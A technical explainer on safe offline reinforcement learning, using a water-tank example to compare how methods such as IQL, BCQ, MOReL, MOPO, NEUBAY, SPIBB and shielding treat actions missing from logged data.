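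Error in V: |τ − 1[Q(s,a) < V(s)]| × (Q(s,a) − V(s))²

Error in Q: (r + γ × V(s′) − Q(s,a))²

The bracket 1[…] equals 1 if the condition inside holds and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.5, every logged action counts equally and V is their average. A higher τ gives more weight to actions that did better than V, so V approaches the value of the best logged action as τ approaches 1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes τ = 0.7 as a balance between using the best observed actions and limiting the influence of noise.

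Suppose the log for a high tank level contains 100 drains worth 0 and 20 holds worth −0.05. The state's value V is then −0.008 with τ = 0.5 and −0.001 with τ = 0.9. Even if the model guesses that filling is worth 5, that guess doesn't affect V, because the log contains no fills at this level.

Training V separately from Q is important for safety because it lets IQL average over the plant's outcomes before favouring the better actions. A simpler version would apply the uneven weighting directly to the outcomes of each action, so lucky outcomes would make a risky action look better than it is. With τ = 0.9, it would value a hold at high at −0.006 instead of −0.05, understating the risk by a factor of almost nine.

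IQL then builds its policy by copying logged actions, each with the weight exp(β × (Q(s,a) − V(s))). A small β gives a near-copy of the old controller, and a large one favours the best logged actions. With β = 3, which Kostrikov and colleagues used for simulated walking robots, the tank's new policy would still hold at high 15% of the time, compared with 17% before. The penalty for an overflow is only 1, so the actions differ too little in value to change the policy much. With a penalty of 100, the policy would almost never hold at high. An engineer who uses IQL therefore has to choose β and the size of the rewards together.

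In a lookup table, this copying gives fill at high zero probability, which has the same effect as a hard ban. A network can still give it some probability, because it can generalise from the logged actions to others. *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) also mentions another way to extract a policy from IQL's values, which combines copying with a direct search for actions with high estimates. That search can again reach unlogged actions.

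The methods restrict filling at high in different ways:

| Method | Type of restriction | Could a high enough estimate lead to a fill at high? |
|---|---|---|
| BCQ with a lookup table | hard ban | no |
| BCQ with a network | hard ban on actions estimated to be rare | only if the network overstates how common fills are |
| BEAR | limit on average distance from the log | yes, if the average stays within the limit |
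| CQL | penalty | yes |
| IQL | copying of logged actions | no, but a policy network may produce one by generalising |

### When is a continuous action "seen"?

Real valves can open by any amount, so banning every opening that isn't in the log would rule out almost all of them. If the log contains an opening of 37.2% at a certain level but not 37.3%, banning 37.3% would be absurd. With continuous actions, "seen" has to mean that enough recorded actions lie nearby in similar states. Someone therefore has to estimate the density of the data and decide how much is enough.

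For continuous actions, BCQ trains a generative model to produce actions resembling those in the log. It draws n candidates from this model, uses a second network to adjust each by at most Φ, and picks the one with the highest estimated value. This amounts to imitation with one candidate and no adjustment, and approaches ordinary Q-learning with very many candidates and unlimited adjustment. How strictly BCQ avoids untried actions therefore depends on n and Φ.

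Drawing more candidates also makes errors in the generative model more dangerous. Suppose the model wrongly gives a 1% probability to opening the inlet wide when the tank is high. A set of 10 candidates will include that action about 10% of the time, and a set of 100 will include it about 63% of the time. If the value network overrates that action, the controller will choose it whenever it appears.

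Density estimates can go wrong in several ways. Operators may have kept a valve either nearly shut or nearly fully open, depending on the shift. A single bell curve fitted to these records peaks near half open, a position nobody used. Kostrikov and colleagues represent IQL's policy with a bell curve that has the same width in every state. If operators varied the valve a lot at the normal level but hardly at all at the high level, a width that suits the normal level is too wide for the high one, and the policy will sometimes choose openings there that never appear in the log.

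Kumar and colleagues point out that methods which need a model of the logging policy are limited by that model's accuracy, and that the policy may be especially complex when the data come from several sources. In rare states, a network also has few records to learn from, so its output may reflect more common states instead, as with the fills at normal. A more cautious rule would return control to the old controller when there are too few similar records, but with continuous readings someone still has to define "similar".

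Even a perfect density estimate measures only how common an action was. If the inlet pump surges at openings above 40%, an opening of 41% may be dangerous even when the log contains hundreds of openings just below it.

### How the methods compare now

Newer methods outperform all of these on standard benchmarks. *Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies* (Lu, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares many of them on D4RL, a widely used collection of logs from simulated robots and mazes. The table shows average scores for kitchen tasks with a robot arm, mazes with a four-legged robot (AntMaze) and simpler mazes (Maze2D). Higher scores are better.

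| Method | Kitchen | AntMaze | Maze2D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 40.7 | 0.0 | 13.0 |
| BCQ | 13.5 | 2.2 | 9.1 |
| CQL | 50.4 | 36.4 | 7.7 |
| IQL | 48.7 | 57.1 | 47.0 |
| IDQL | 66.6 | 75.2 | 79.2 |
| SAGE | 85.6 | 84.5 | 163.1 |

BCQ's low scores in the mazes are consistent with it mostly imitating the logged data, since good routes there require combining parts of several poor ones. IDQL combines IQL with a diffusion model, which can represent separate clusters of actions. IDQL's higher scores suggest that using a single bell curve limited IQL's performance.

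SAGE, Lu and colleagues' own method, combines a ban with a penalty. A diffusion model proposes many plans, and SAGE discards the 20% whose first steps fit the plant's logged behaviour worst. It then subtracts a penalty for poor fit from the scores of the rest. Because SAGE always keeps 80% of the plans, it would still choose one even if every plan were dangerous.

The size of these gaps is uncertain. Lu and colleagues ran IDQL and SAGE themselves but took the scores for BCQ, CQL and IQL from earlier publications. They also appear to have swapped CQL's scores for the medium and large AntMaze tasks, which doesn't change the average. Small details of the code also affect the scores. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) found five changes to IQL's settings that each cut its total score by 14% to 17%.

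The larger problem for safety is that these scores measure only how well a policy does its task, not how often it took actions missing from the log. A method can score higher by taking untried actions that happen to work in the simulator.

### Safe-Support Q-Learning

In *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (April 2026), Lim, Jeong and Lee point out that staying close to a log doesn't make a policy safe if the log contains unsafe states. Their method therefore assumes a behaviour policy that never leaves a safe set of states. This policy can come from a hand-written controller or from a network fitted to a log without unsafe states.

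The method replaces the maximum in Q-learning with a smoother quantity:

r + γ × λ × ln Σ π̃_b(a|s′) × exp(Q(s′,a)/λ)

The final policy chooses each action in proportion to π̃_b(a|s) × exp(Q(s,a)/λ), where π̃_b is the behaviour policy, smoothed slightly so that every action has some probability. This is equivalent to penalising distance from π̃_b with weight λ. Smoothing keeps the penalty finite for actions the behaviour policy never takes. Without it, the penalty would be infinite and those actions would be banned.

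Suppose smoothing assigns a 1% probability to filling when the tank is high, and the estimates are again 5 for filling and 0 for the other two actions. With λ = 1, the value passed back to earlier states drops from 5 to about 0.9, a large improvement, but the new policy still fills the high tank 60% of the time. With λ = 5, the policy fills it only 2.7% of the time, but it also copies most of the old controller's holds.

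Lim and colleagues argue that smoothing doesn't affect safety, because only the unsmoothed behaviour policy collects data. Collecting data this way protects the plant during training, but the formula for the final policy contains the smoothed version. They also acknowledge that a behaviour policy fitted to a log isn't strictly safe when it runs, because fitting may give some probability to states outside the safe data, so they use the fitted policy only as a constraint during learning, not to control anything.

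Removing unsafe records also has a drawback. Once the tank's only overflow is gone from the log, holding at high looks as safe as draining. In one of Lim and colleagues' tests, an agent crosses a frozen lake with holes in it, and the estimates for unsafe moves stay at their initial value of zero. Zero is a pessimistic estimate there because the only reward is for reaching the goal, so no move can be worth less. In the tank, accidents earn −1 and everything else earns 0, so zero would be the most optimistic estimate possible.

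They also compared the method with BCQ, BEAR, CQL, IQL and others on CartPole, a small simulation in which a cart balances a pole. With discrete actions, their method consistently reached the best possible score, while most of the others failed or were unstable. When scores were equal, the pole usually tilted less under their method, which they treat as a sign of safer behaviour.

The method did poorly when the actions were continuous and the behaviour policy had to be estimated from a log. The estimated policy was too inaccurate, the value estimates became unreliable, and the controller was so cautious that it scored badly. Some older methods did better by extrapolating beyond the data. Most plants with continuous valves and only archived data face these conditions.

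## How should a planner use a learned model where data are missing?

Most of the offline methods so far evaluate actions only in states that appear in the log. With a model of the plant, a planner can also simulate an action and what could follow it, including in states the old controller never reached. But a learned model, like a learned value function, gives a prediction for every state-action pair, whether or not the log covers it. The planner relies on all of these predictions equally unless an engineer builds in a way to distinguish those supported by data from those that aren't.

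### How a planner exploits model errors

Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans whose true scores all lie between 0 and 1, and the model wrongly gives ten of them a score of 5. The model scores 99% of the plans correctly, but the planner picks one of the other ten because their scores are highest. Researchers call this model exploitation. Partly for this reason, the survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a model's accuracy doesn't show that decisions based on it are safe.

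Suppose each fill of the tank earns a bonus of 0.1, a flood or an overflow still carries a penalty of 1, and the discount γ is still 0.9. No logged fill ended in a flood, so the model predicts that filling a high tank leaves it high. Starting from normal, the planner can fill at every step for a predicted total of 1.0. Alternating between filling at normal and draining at high, which the log supports, earns only 0.53. The planner therefore keeps filling, and in Plant B its second fill floods the room.

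Errors also compound over simulated steps, because each prediction becomes the input to the next. If the model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, the chance that it has gone wrong at least once is about 10% by step 10 and about 63% by step 100. After a wrong step, the simulation may enter states with even less data.

In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) compared two models trained on recordings of a four-legged robot. One learned to predict a single step ahead, and the other learned from its own multi-step predictions. On episodes kept out of training, the first model's error over 368 steps, about seven seconds, was 5.9 times the second's. On two of these episodes, the first model did much worse than predicting the average state. Yet it was slightly better at predicting one step on short stretches of data, so a one-step test would have favoured the wrong model for planning.

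### MOReL stops at unknown pairs

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, make the planner avoid parts of the model that lack support. The method has four steps:

1. Train four neural networks on the same log, each with different random starting weights and a different order of the data.
2. For any state-action pair, compare the networks' predictions of the next state. The disagreement is the largest distance between any two of them.
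3. Mark the pair unknown if the disagreement exceeds a threshold. In the simulation, an unknown pair leads to an extra state called HALT, which has no exit and costs κ at every step.
4. Search for the policy with the highest score in this pessimistic model.

If the detector marks filling a high tank as unknown and κ is 1, filling it gives a reward of 0.1, followed by a penalty of 1 at every later step. The discounted value is 0.1 − 9 = −8.9, so the planner drains the tank instead. The same penalty applies to draining a low tank if that action is unknown, even though it may be harmless.

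Unlike a ban on unlogged actions, MOReL can permit a state-action pair that never occurs in the log, provided that the networks' predictions for it are close. The planner can then use what the model has learned from similar pairs, but safety depends on how well the detector flags pairs for which the model is unreliable.

### What the bound guarantees for the tank

The theory behind MOReL uses a stricter detector than the four networks. A pair counts as known only if someone can guarantee that the model's next-state probabilities are within α of the true ones. The distance here is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the plant give to any event. Let J be a policy's expected discounted reward, R the largest possible size of a reward, and d₀ the error in the model's starting states. With κ = R, every policy satisfies

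J(real plant) ≥ J(pessimistic model) − 2R/(1−γ) × d₀ − 2γR/(1−γ)² × α

A policy can't do much worse on the plant than in the pessimistic model, provided that the model is accurate wherever the detector classifies it as accurate. For the tank, R = 1, and if the starting states are exact, the policy's score on the plant can fall short of its score in the model by at most 180α. With α = 1%, the policy that alternates between filling and draining is guaranteed to score at least 0.53 − 1.8, or about −1.3, which is too low to rule out an overflow.

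Even α = 1% requires about 300 records of a pair, all with the same outcome, to show with 95% confidence that other outcomes occur less than 1% of the time. Only holding at normal, with 380 records, could meet this requirement. Reducing the possible shortfall to 0.01 would take about 54,000 records of each pair, again with no differing outcomes.

A second bound compares the learned policy with the best possible one:

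J(best) − J(learned) ≤ ε + 4R/(1−γ) × d₀ + 4γR/(1−γ)² × α + 2R/(1−γ) × E[γ^T]

Here ε is the planner's own error, and T is the number of steps before the best policy first takes an unknown pair. If it never does, the last term is zero. If a crew wants to empty the tank for cleaning, the best policy drains at normal and then at low, so T = 1 and the last term is 18. Scores can differ by at most 20, so the bound is almost useless for this job. If the unknown pair came after 50 steps, the term would be about 0.1.

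Kidambi and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no offline method can improve on this dependence on missing data by more than a logarithmic factor. The loss comes from the missing data rather than from pessimism, because nothing in the log identifies which missing action is the good one.

### How much pessimism works in practice?

Nobody can guarantee α for neural networks, so the practical version uses disagreement among the networks instead. Kidambi and colleagues varied the disagreement threshold on a simulated hopping robot. The table gives each threshold as a multiple of the largest disagreement on any logged state-action pair.

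| Threshold | Score in the pessimistic model | Score in the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,315 | 2,082 |
| 0.5 | 3,075 | 3,360 |
| 1 | 3,543 | 3,596 |
| 5 | 3,246 | 3,028 |
| No detector | 3,656 | 2,810 |

Without a detector, the planner's predicted score was the highest, but its actual score was one of the lowest. With a very low detector threshold, the planner was too restricted to find a good policy. A middle setting worked best, but such settings were chosen using trials in the simulator, which an engineer with only a log can't run.

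In these tests, a simulated run ended at an unknown pair, with no extra penalty. Kidambi and colleagues found that the size of the penalty hardly mattered, because ending a run already cuts off the positive rewards the robot earns for moving forward. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly sends unknown pairs to a final state with a reward of zero. A tank without a production bonus can score at most zero, so a planner given that reward would have no reason to avoid HALT. The penalty for HALT therefore has to be worse than any score the plant can otherwise produce.

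### MOPO subtracts a penalty

Stopping at every unknown pair rules out plans that pass briefly through uncertain territory and come back. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, let the simulation continue but reduce the reward:

r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) − λ × u(s,a)

The term u(s,a) estimates the model's error for action a in state s. A policy's score in the model differs from its score on the plant by exactly γ times a sum over the simulated steps. Each step contributes the value of the next state the model predicts minus the value of the next state the plant would produce. If rewards never exceed R in size, that difference is at most R/(1−γ) times the model's total variation error. So if u is never smaller than that error and λ = γR/(1−γ), the policy's penalised score in the model can't exceed its score on the plant.

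For the tank, λ = 9. A fill at high with the maximum error of 1 gets a penalty of 9, the same as HALT. But if u is 0.005, the penalty is 0.045, and the bonus of 0.1 outweighs it.

The theory assumes that a valid u is given. In practice, each of MOPO's networks predicts a standard deviation along with the next state, and u is the largest of these standard deviations. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this has no theoretical guarantee, and they let the user choose λ. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), methods of this kind typically use the disagreement among the networks instead.

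The best evidence for MOPO comes from a test where the log showed a simulated two-legged robot running, but the new reward was for jumping. MOPO scored 4,017, while the best run in the log scored 1,809 and the best method without a plant model scored 1,070. A plan that goes beyond the logged data can therefore score much higher than any run in it. MOPO did worse on logs from a single half-trained controller. On a walking robot it scored 18, compared with 81 for a method that stayed close to the logged actions, perhaps because the log contained too little variety to train a good model.

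### COMBO lowers values instead

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *COMBO*, avoid estimating the model's error at all. They extend conservative Q-learning, which lowers value estimates for actions outside the data, to simulated states. Training minimises

β × [mean Q on simulated pairs − mean Q on logged pairs] + ½ × (Q-learning error)²

The first part lowers the values of pairs that the policy visits in the model and raises those of logged pairs. Where a pair is equally common in both, the two effects cancel. A fill at high occurs only in simulation, so the first part only lowers its value. If values are stored in a lookup table and half the training data are simulated by following the current policy, each update subtracts 2β from that pair's value, however often the policy tries it. If β is small, the production bonus can still outweigh this penalty.

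Like conservative Q-learning, COMBO gives a cautious estimate of a policy's value if β is large enough, but only on average over the starting states. The paper's experiments also cast doubt on MOPO's penalty, because MOPO's uncertainty measure predicted the model's actual error poorly on the jumping task and one other. COMBO scored 5,309 on the jumping task. When a robot arm had to close a door using data mostly about opening it, COMBO succeeded 98% of the time, compared with 66% for MOPO and 43% for MOReL. Yu and colleagues also chose β with a rule that uses only the log, which is more realistic for a plant.

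### When the networks agree on a wrong answer

Disagreement measures how much the networks' predictions differ, so it misses any error they all share. None of the four tank networks was trained on a fill that caused a flood, so all four may predict that a fill at high is harmless. If they do, the detector marks the pair as known, and neither MOReL nor a penalty based on disagreement protects the tank.

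Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, tested a related failure. They trained three networks to predict a simulation in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block, then changed the conditions. On a slippery floor, the error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.79 times normal, but disagreement among the networks fell to 0.77 times normal. An alarm tuned to go off in 5% of ordinary runs went off in only 2% of the slippery ones. Changing the lighting, which did not affect the physics, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did.

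The networks received the robot's speed as an input and made little use of how the block had responded to earlier pushes, so they couldn't detect the slippery floor. Khan and Šiljak don't expect a more varied set of networks to fix this. The gap between each prediction and the next observation did grow on the slippery floor. This growing gap can warn an operator, but only after the robot has acted, which is too late to judge a first fill at high.

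Even under normal conditions, disagreement ranked errors reasonably well one step ahead but hardly better than chance over long simulations. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) also found that disagreement had a correlation of 0.678 with the size of the error when actions came from a policy trained for the task, but only 0.027 when they were random. A planner looking for a better policy may move away from the trained policy's actions and towards ones more like the random actions, for which disagreement was almost uncorrelated with error.

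Disagreement can also rank errors correctly but understate their size. Singh tested a model from *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025), which adapts MOPO for real robots. Over 100 steps, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90, but only 4.6% of the errors fell within one standard deviation, compared with the expected 68%.

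One cause was that the software averaged the five networks' predictions after every step and gave all five the average as their next input, which repeatedly reduced the differences between their predictions. When each network continued from its own prediction, coverage rose to 33%. The networks also shared most of their structure. A larger λ can correct a constant underestimate, but this underestimate grew with the length of the simulation. Singh used data from one robot and trained no policies, so it is unclear how much these errors would harm a controller.

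### The case against pessimism

A pessimistic planner may never discover that an action missing from the log is better. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two slot machines. The log covers only the first, which pays out half the time. With a large enough uncertainty penalty, the agent plays that machine forever.

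Suppose instead that an agent with 100 plays tries the second machine ten times and then stays with the better one. If the second machine pays out 80% of the time, the agent wins about 80 times instead of 50. If it pays out 20% of the time, the agent still wins about 47 times. Refusing to experiment would avoid a loss of about 3 wins but give up a possible gain of about 30, so it is a poor choice when mistakes do this little harm.

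NEUBAY trains 100 networks and treats each as a possible version of the real plant. Each simulated run uses one network throughout. The policy has a memory and maximises its average reward over all 100 networks, with no penalty for uncertainty, so it can learn to test an uncertain action, observe the result and adjust.

Without a penalty, the wrong value estimates from the previous section become a threat again. NEUBAY counters them with long simulations. After H steps, the target for a value estimate is

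r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(H−1) r_H + γ^H × Q(final state)

A wrong guess of 5 for the final value contributes 4.5 to the target after one step, but only 0.03 after 50. After 50 steps, the target depends mostly on simulated rewards, so the plant model has to stay accurate for longer. NEUBAY normalises the signals inside each network to keep predictions from growing out of control, and it ends a run when the networks' predictions differ more than they do on any logged pair.

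Unlike MOReL, NEUBAY does not penalize that ending, and it uses the value estimate for whatever comes next. If a run starts at high and the first action is a fill, the run may end after one step, and the wrong guess of 5 still counts for 4.5. If all the networks wrongly predict that the fill is harmless, the run continues and the simulated rewards are wrong.

Good scores in the tests depended on long runs, many of which lasted between 64 and 512 steps. Ni and colleagues ended runs sooner by lowering the cut-off to the level of disagreement that 10% of logged pairs exceed, and the average score on simulated walking and running robots fell from 80.1 to 22.5. The following table compares NEUBAY with the best conservative method on each benchmark. For Adroit (a robot hand) and AntMaze, the comparison includes only methods that learn a plant model.

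| Benchmark | NEUBAY | Best conservative method |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL walking and running (12 logs) | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL walking and running (9 logs) | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit (6 logs) | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze (6 logs) | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY had a lower average on all four benchmarks, but it set the record on 7 of the 33 logs. It was among the best methods on 5 of the 11 logs from poor controllers and 5 of the 7 from a mediocre controller with a fair variety of actions, but on only 3 of the 15 from a mediocre controller with little variety.

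Adding a penalty to NEUBAY is a fairer test of pessimism because everything else stays the same. On the D4RL robots, a small penalty hardly changed the average score, while the largest cut it to 57.4. But on one log from a hopping robot, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. Pessimism is therefore most likely to hurt performance when the old controller was poor, the log still covers enough to train a good model, and the new controller is allowed to experiment. Many plant logs come from a competent controller that nearly always responds the same way, which favours pessimism.

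### Policies that keep learning after deployment

In *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026), Ni, Jain and colleagues argue that if a policy will keep learning in use, offline training should prepare it for that. The policy needs a memory of what has happened, some tendency to try uncertain actions, and the ability to correct its mistakes. It can adapt by using its memory, by planning with new observations, or by updating its parameters temporarily or permanently.

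Pessimism about actions missing from the data can do lasting damage. If offline training gives an action almost no probability, the policy will rarely try it later and may never learn that it works. Further training can narrow the range of actions even more.

Bayes' rule describes the ideal form of this learning. The probability of each possible plant, given the log and what has happened since deployment, is proportional to

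(probability of the plant given the log) × (probability of the new observations in that plant)

In the tank example, the log can't change the relative probabilities of Plants A and B. A single fill at high would show which plant is the real one, but it would flood the room if that is Plant B.

A Bayesian agent can be cautious about untried actions. If a flood is 1,000 times as bad as a successful fill is good, the agent won't fill unless it puts the chance of Plant B below about 0.1%. But the log can't supply this probability. If none of NEUBAY's 100 networks predicts a flood, the agent treats the chance as zero. An engineer could include some models in which the fill causes a flood, but would then be adding by hand a warning that the log lacks.

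The September paper is a position paper with no experiments. Ni and colleagues say that existing benchmarks rarely measure improvement after deployment, and they propose adding up the rewards over several episodes. This would favor fast learning, but high rewards in later episodes could offset a disaster in the first.

### When one failure is too many

Average reward is a poor measure of safety for both sides of this debate. On one log from a walking robot, NEUBAY scored an average of 106.4, with a standard deviation of 23.0 across training runs. A more conservative method scored 95.5, with a standard deviation of 0.4. NEUBAY's average is higher, but a plant installs one policy, and an unlucky training run could produce a much worse one. A penalty doesn't guarantee consistency either, since MOPO's results also varied widely on some logs.

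The number of test episodes is also too small. Each NEUBAY result comes from six trained policies with 20 episodes each. Even if all 120 episodes had passed without an accident, the true accident rate could be as high as 2.5% per episode. The benchmarks also don't report accident rates. MOReL's bound is more relevant to safety because it can give an upper limit on the expected penalty from accidents, but a useful limit would require far more data from the tank.

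If one failure is unacceptable, the planner should treat missing data on a potentially disastrous action as a reason to stop, even when the networks agree that the action is safe. Ni and colleagues partly agree. They advise bringing uncertainty penalties back to NEUBAY in safety-critical settings, and the September paper says adaptive policies can still be cautious. But a penalty isn't enough if a large enough reward can outweigh it, because the planner could still risk the unacceptable failure.

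Learning after deployment can still be acceptable for actions whose worst plausible result the plant can withstand, such as a supervised drain at low. It doesn't help with a first fill at high, because the policy can't use its memory to correct the mistake until the damage is done. The crew can instead find out which plant they have by checking whether the inlet has a cut-off valve.

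## When should the new controller copy the old one or be blocked?

Even with a penalty for missing data, the learner can still choose an untried action if the reward is large enough. An engineer can prevent this where the log has little data by making the new controller copy the old one or by blocking the action. Both rules usually have the same result for filling when the level is high, since the old controller never did that. They differ for holding when the level is high, which led to the log's only overflow, because copying can repeat that action while blocking prevents it.

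### Copying where records are scarce

SPIBB (safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping) changes the old policy only where the log has enough records. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes introduced it in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017). It has three steps:

1. List every state-action pair that occurs no more than N times in the log.
2. Give each listed pair the same probability as under the old policy.
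3. In each state, give all the remaining probability to the unlisted action with the highest estimated value.

The values come from a plant model that uses the log's frequencies as probabilities. Changing the policy changes the values, so the algorithm repeats the third step until the policy stops changing.

With N = 50, the list for the tank contains draining at low (0 records), filling at high (0) and holding at high (20). At high, the new policy therefore never fills, holds with probability 20/120, and drains with the remaining probability of 100/120, because draining is the only unlisted action. These are the old controller's probabilities, so the risk of an overflow at high does not change.

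The algorithm can still plan around these holds. Suppose again that each fill earns 0.1, an overflow costs 1 and γ is 0.9. Without the holds, starting from normal and alternating between filling at normal and draining at high would earn 0.53. With them, filling at normal earns only 0.44, while draining at normal and then refilling from low earns 0.47. The new controller therefore drains at normal and avoids the high level.

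SPIBB comes with a guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's score on the real plant is at least the old policy's score minus ζ, where

ζ = 4V/(1−γ) × √((2/N) × ln(2|S||A|2^|S|/δ)) − predicted improvement

Here V is the largest possible size of a total discounted reward, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and the predicted improvement is the gain over the old policy in the learned model. Earlier results required many records of every state-action pair in the plant. For the tank, guaranteeing a score within 1 of the best would take about 640,000 records of each of the nine pairs, including filling at high. SPIBB doesn't require this because it copies the old policy for rare pairs.

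The formula is still far too loose for the tank at any useful N, so the tank's protection comes from copying the old controller. With N = 50 and δ = 0.05, the first term is about 226, although no two scores can differ by more than 20. Reducing that term to 1 would take an N of about 2.5 million, which would put every pair in the log on the list and make the new controller copy the old one everywhere.

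Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB 100,000 times, each time generating a dataset, training a policy on it and measuring the policy's score. SPIBB beat the competing methods on average and in the worst 1% of runs.

These scores measure safety only as improvement over the old policy. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen point out in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that SPIBB sets no limit on accidents and assumes the old policy is safe. If the old controller took a harmful action only rarely, SPIBB would preserve that behavior because the data would contain too few examples of it.

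### Letting rare actions be dropped

A variant of SPIBB lets the probability of a listed action fall but not rise. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) explains that this variant removes all probability from rare actions whose estimated value is lower than that of the alternatives. In the tank, holding at high looks slightly worse than draining, so the new controller always drains. The safety proof no longer holds for this variant, but Laroche and colleagues found it safer than the original in their experiments.

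The variant could go wrong if the old controller used a rare action only in emergencies. Suppose operators opened an emergency drain four times, always when the tank was about to overflow, and it overflowed anyway. If the log records the state only as "high", it shows an accident after every use of the drain, so the variant removes that action, while the original rule would keep it.

The 2019 paper uses N = 10 because that seemed to be the best compromise in its experiments. With N = 10, holding at high is no longer on the tank's list, so even the original SPIBB stops holding there. The lower threshold makes the tank safer in this case because SPIBB then takes the one recorded overflow into account. But with N = 10, SPIBB could also treat holding as safe because of good luck. If each hold has a 5% risk of overflow, there is a 57% chance that 11 in a row pass without one.

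### Changing the policy in small steps

Counting records is impractical when the state is an image or a long list of sensor readings. Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025), in *Deep SPI*, limit how far the policy can move in one update instead:

2 − C ≤ π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s) ≤ C

C lies between 1 and 2, and the guarantee for policies trained with a learned plant model holds only if C is less than 1/γ. With γ = 0.9, no action's probability may rise or fall by more than about 11% of its current value in one update. An action with zero probability stays at zero, so a controller that never fills a high tank won't start doing so. The probability of holding when the tank is high could fall from 16.7% to 14.8% in one update, and getting it below 1% would take about 24 updates.

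Each update needs new data from the latest policy, so Deep SPI mainly suits controllers that are already running. An engineer who has only an old log can make just one small update.

Small steps are meant to limit the damage from a bad abstraction. Delgrange and colleagues give an example in which the learner treats two states as one because the old policy earns about the same in both. Suppose one state occurs 95% of the time and the other 5%, and a new action earns 2 in the common state but −40 in the rare one. Occasional trials will mostly earn 2, but a controller that always takes the new action will earn 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 40 = −0.1 on average. A tank log that records both 81% and 98% full as "high" could mislead a learner in the same way.

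The bound on the possible loss multiplies the model's average error by the average episode length and by

1/(1/D − γ) + 1/(1−γ)

where D is the largest ratio between the new and old probabilities of any action. With γ = 0.9, this factor is 29 if no probability rises by more than 5%, and 120 if the limit is 10%. The guarantee thus weakens quickly as the steps get larger.

In a small maze built around the two-state problem, Deep SPI learned to tell the two states apart and earned a reward of about 8, while PPO, a standard method that also discourages large updates, merged them and earned about 4.8. Across 57 Atari games, Deep SPI scored higher overall than PPO. The practical algorithm discourages steps outside the permitted range but doesn't prevent them, because strict enforcement is much harder. Like the earlier benchmarks, these tests measured rewards and not accidents.

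### What a shield has to know

Copying the old controller protects a plant only as well as that controller did. A shield can also block actions that the old controller took. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two places to put a shield. A shield before the learner gives it a list of safe actions, and a shield after the learner replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. In both places, the shield should interfere only when an action could endanger safety.

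The designer supplies a safety rule and a simplified model of the plant. An algorithm uses them to define a game in which the plant makes any move the model allows, the controller responds, and the controller loses if the rule is ever broken. The shield permits an action only if the controller can still avoid losing afterward, whatever the plant does.

Blocking unsafe actions requires planning ahead. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a 100-litre tank whose open valve lets in one or two litres per step. The tank must never become full, and the valve must not change position too often. If the valve has to stay open for three steps after opening, up to six litres can flow in before it closes. The shield must therefore block opening the valve at 94 litres or more, even though the tank is not yet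 full.

The guarantee holds only if the model allows everything the real plant can do. The model may allow more, but this makes the shield stricter. An engineer who doesn't know whether the tank is in Plant A or Plant B has to add to the model, by hand, the possibility that filling the tank when its level is high causes a flood. The shield then blocks that action in both plants.

### Shields built from learned automata

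Waga and colleagues' dynamic shielding learns the model from traces while the controller trains. It uses a version of RPNI, the state-merging algorithm described earlier, and rebuilds the shield regularly. If an action ended badly in one state, merging lets the shield block it in a similar state where the controller has never tried it. To avoid blocking too much based on little evidence, the algorithm merges two states only if the traces share a long enough sequence of steps after both.

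The standard construction would block actions with no recorded outcome, because the learned model contains no safe move after them. Waga and colleagues wanted the controller to explore, so they treated unknown outcomes as safe. Their shield would therefore permit filling at high, which has no records. It would block holding at high, because the plant's responses count as moves in the game and one of the 20 recorded responses was an overflow.

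Dynamic shielding is a reasonable choice for training in a simulator. On all seven benchmarks, it led to fewer training episodes with undesired behaviour than training without a shield. The number of these episodes fell by 77% for a racing car, but only from about 7,000 to 5,600 in a grid with two robots. In that grid, the final controllers also avoided undesired behaviour slightly less often than those trained without a shield, in 73% of episodes compared with 80%. Waga and colleagues prove that the shield is safe once the learned model covers everything the real system can do, which may take a great deal of exploration. They also assume that the controller's and environment's moves together determine how the system responds.

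Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022), in *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, use a version of Alergia to learn an MDP, which allows for chance. For each action, they calculate the highest probability of staying safe over the next few steps. The shield blocks an action if this probability is less than λ times that of the safest action available. With λ = 0.95, the shield would just allow holding at high, because the chance of staying safe, estimated from the log, is 95% after a hold and 100% after a drain.

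During training, the method assumes that an action with no recorded outcome leaves the state unchanged, but for the final shield it assumes that such an action breaks the safety rule. If the log had no record of filling at the high level, the controller would be allowed to do it while learning but not afterwards. Someone with only an old log can use the second setting from the start, although merging states can still make an untried action look as if it has been tried.

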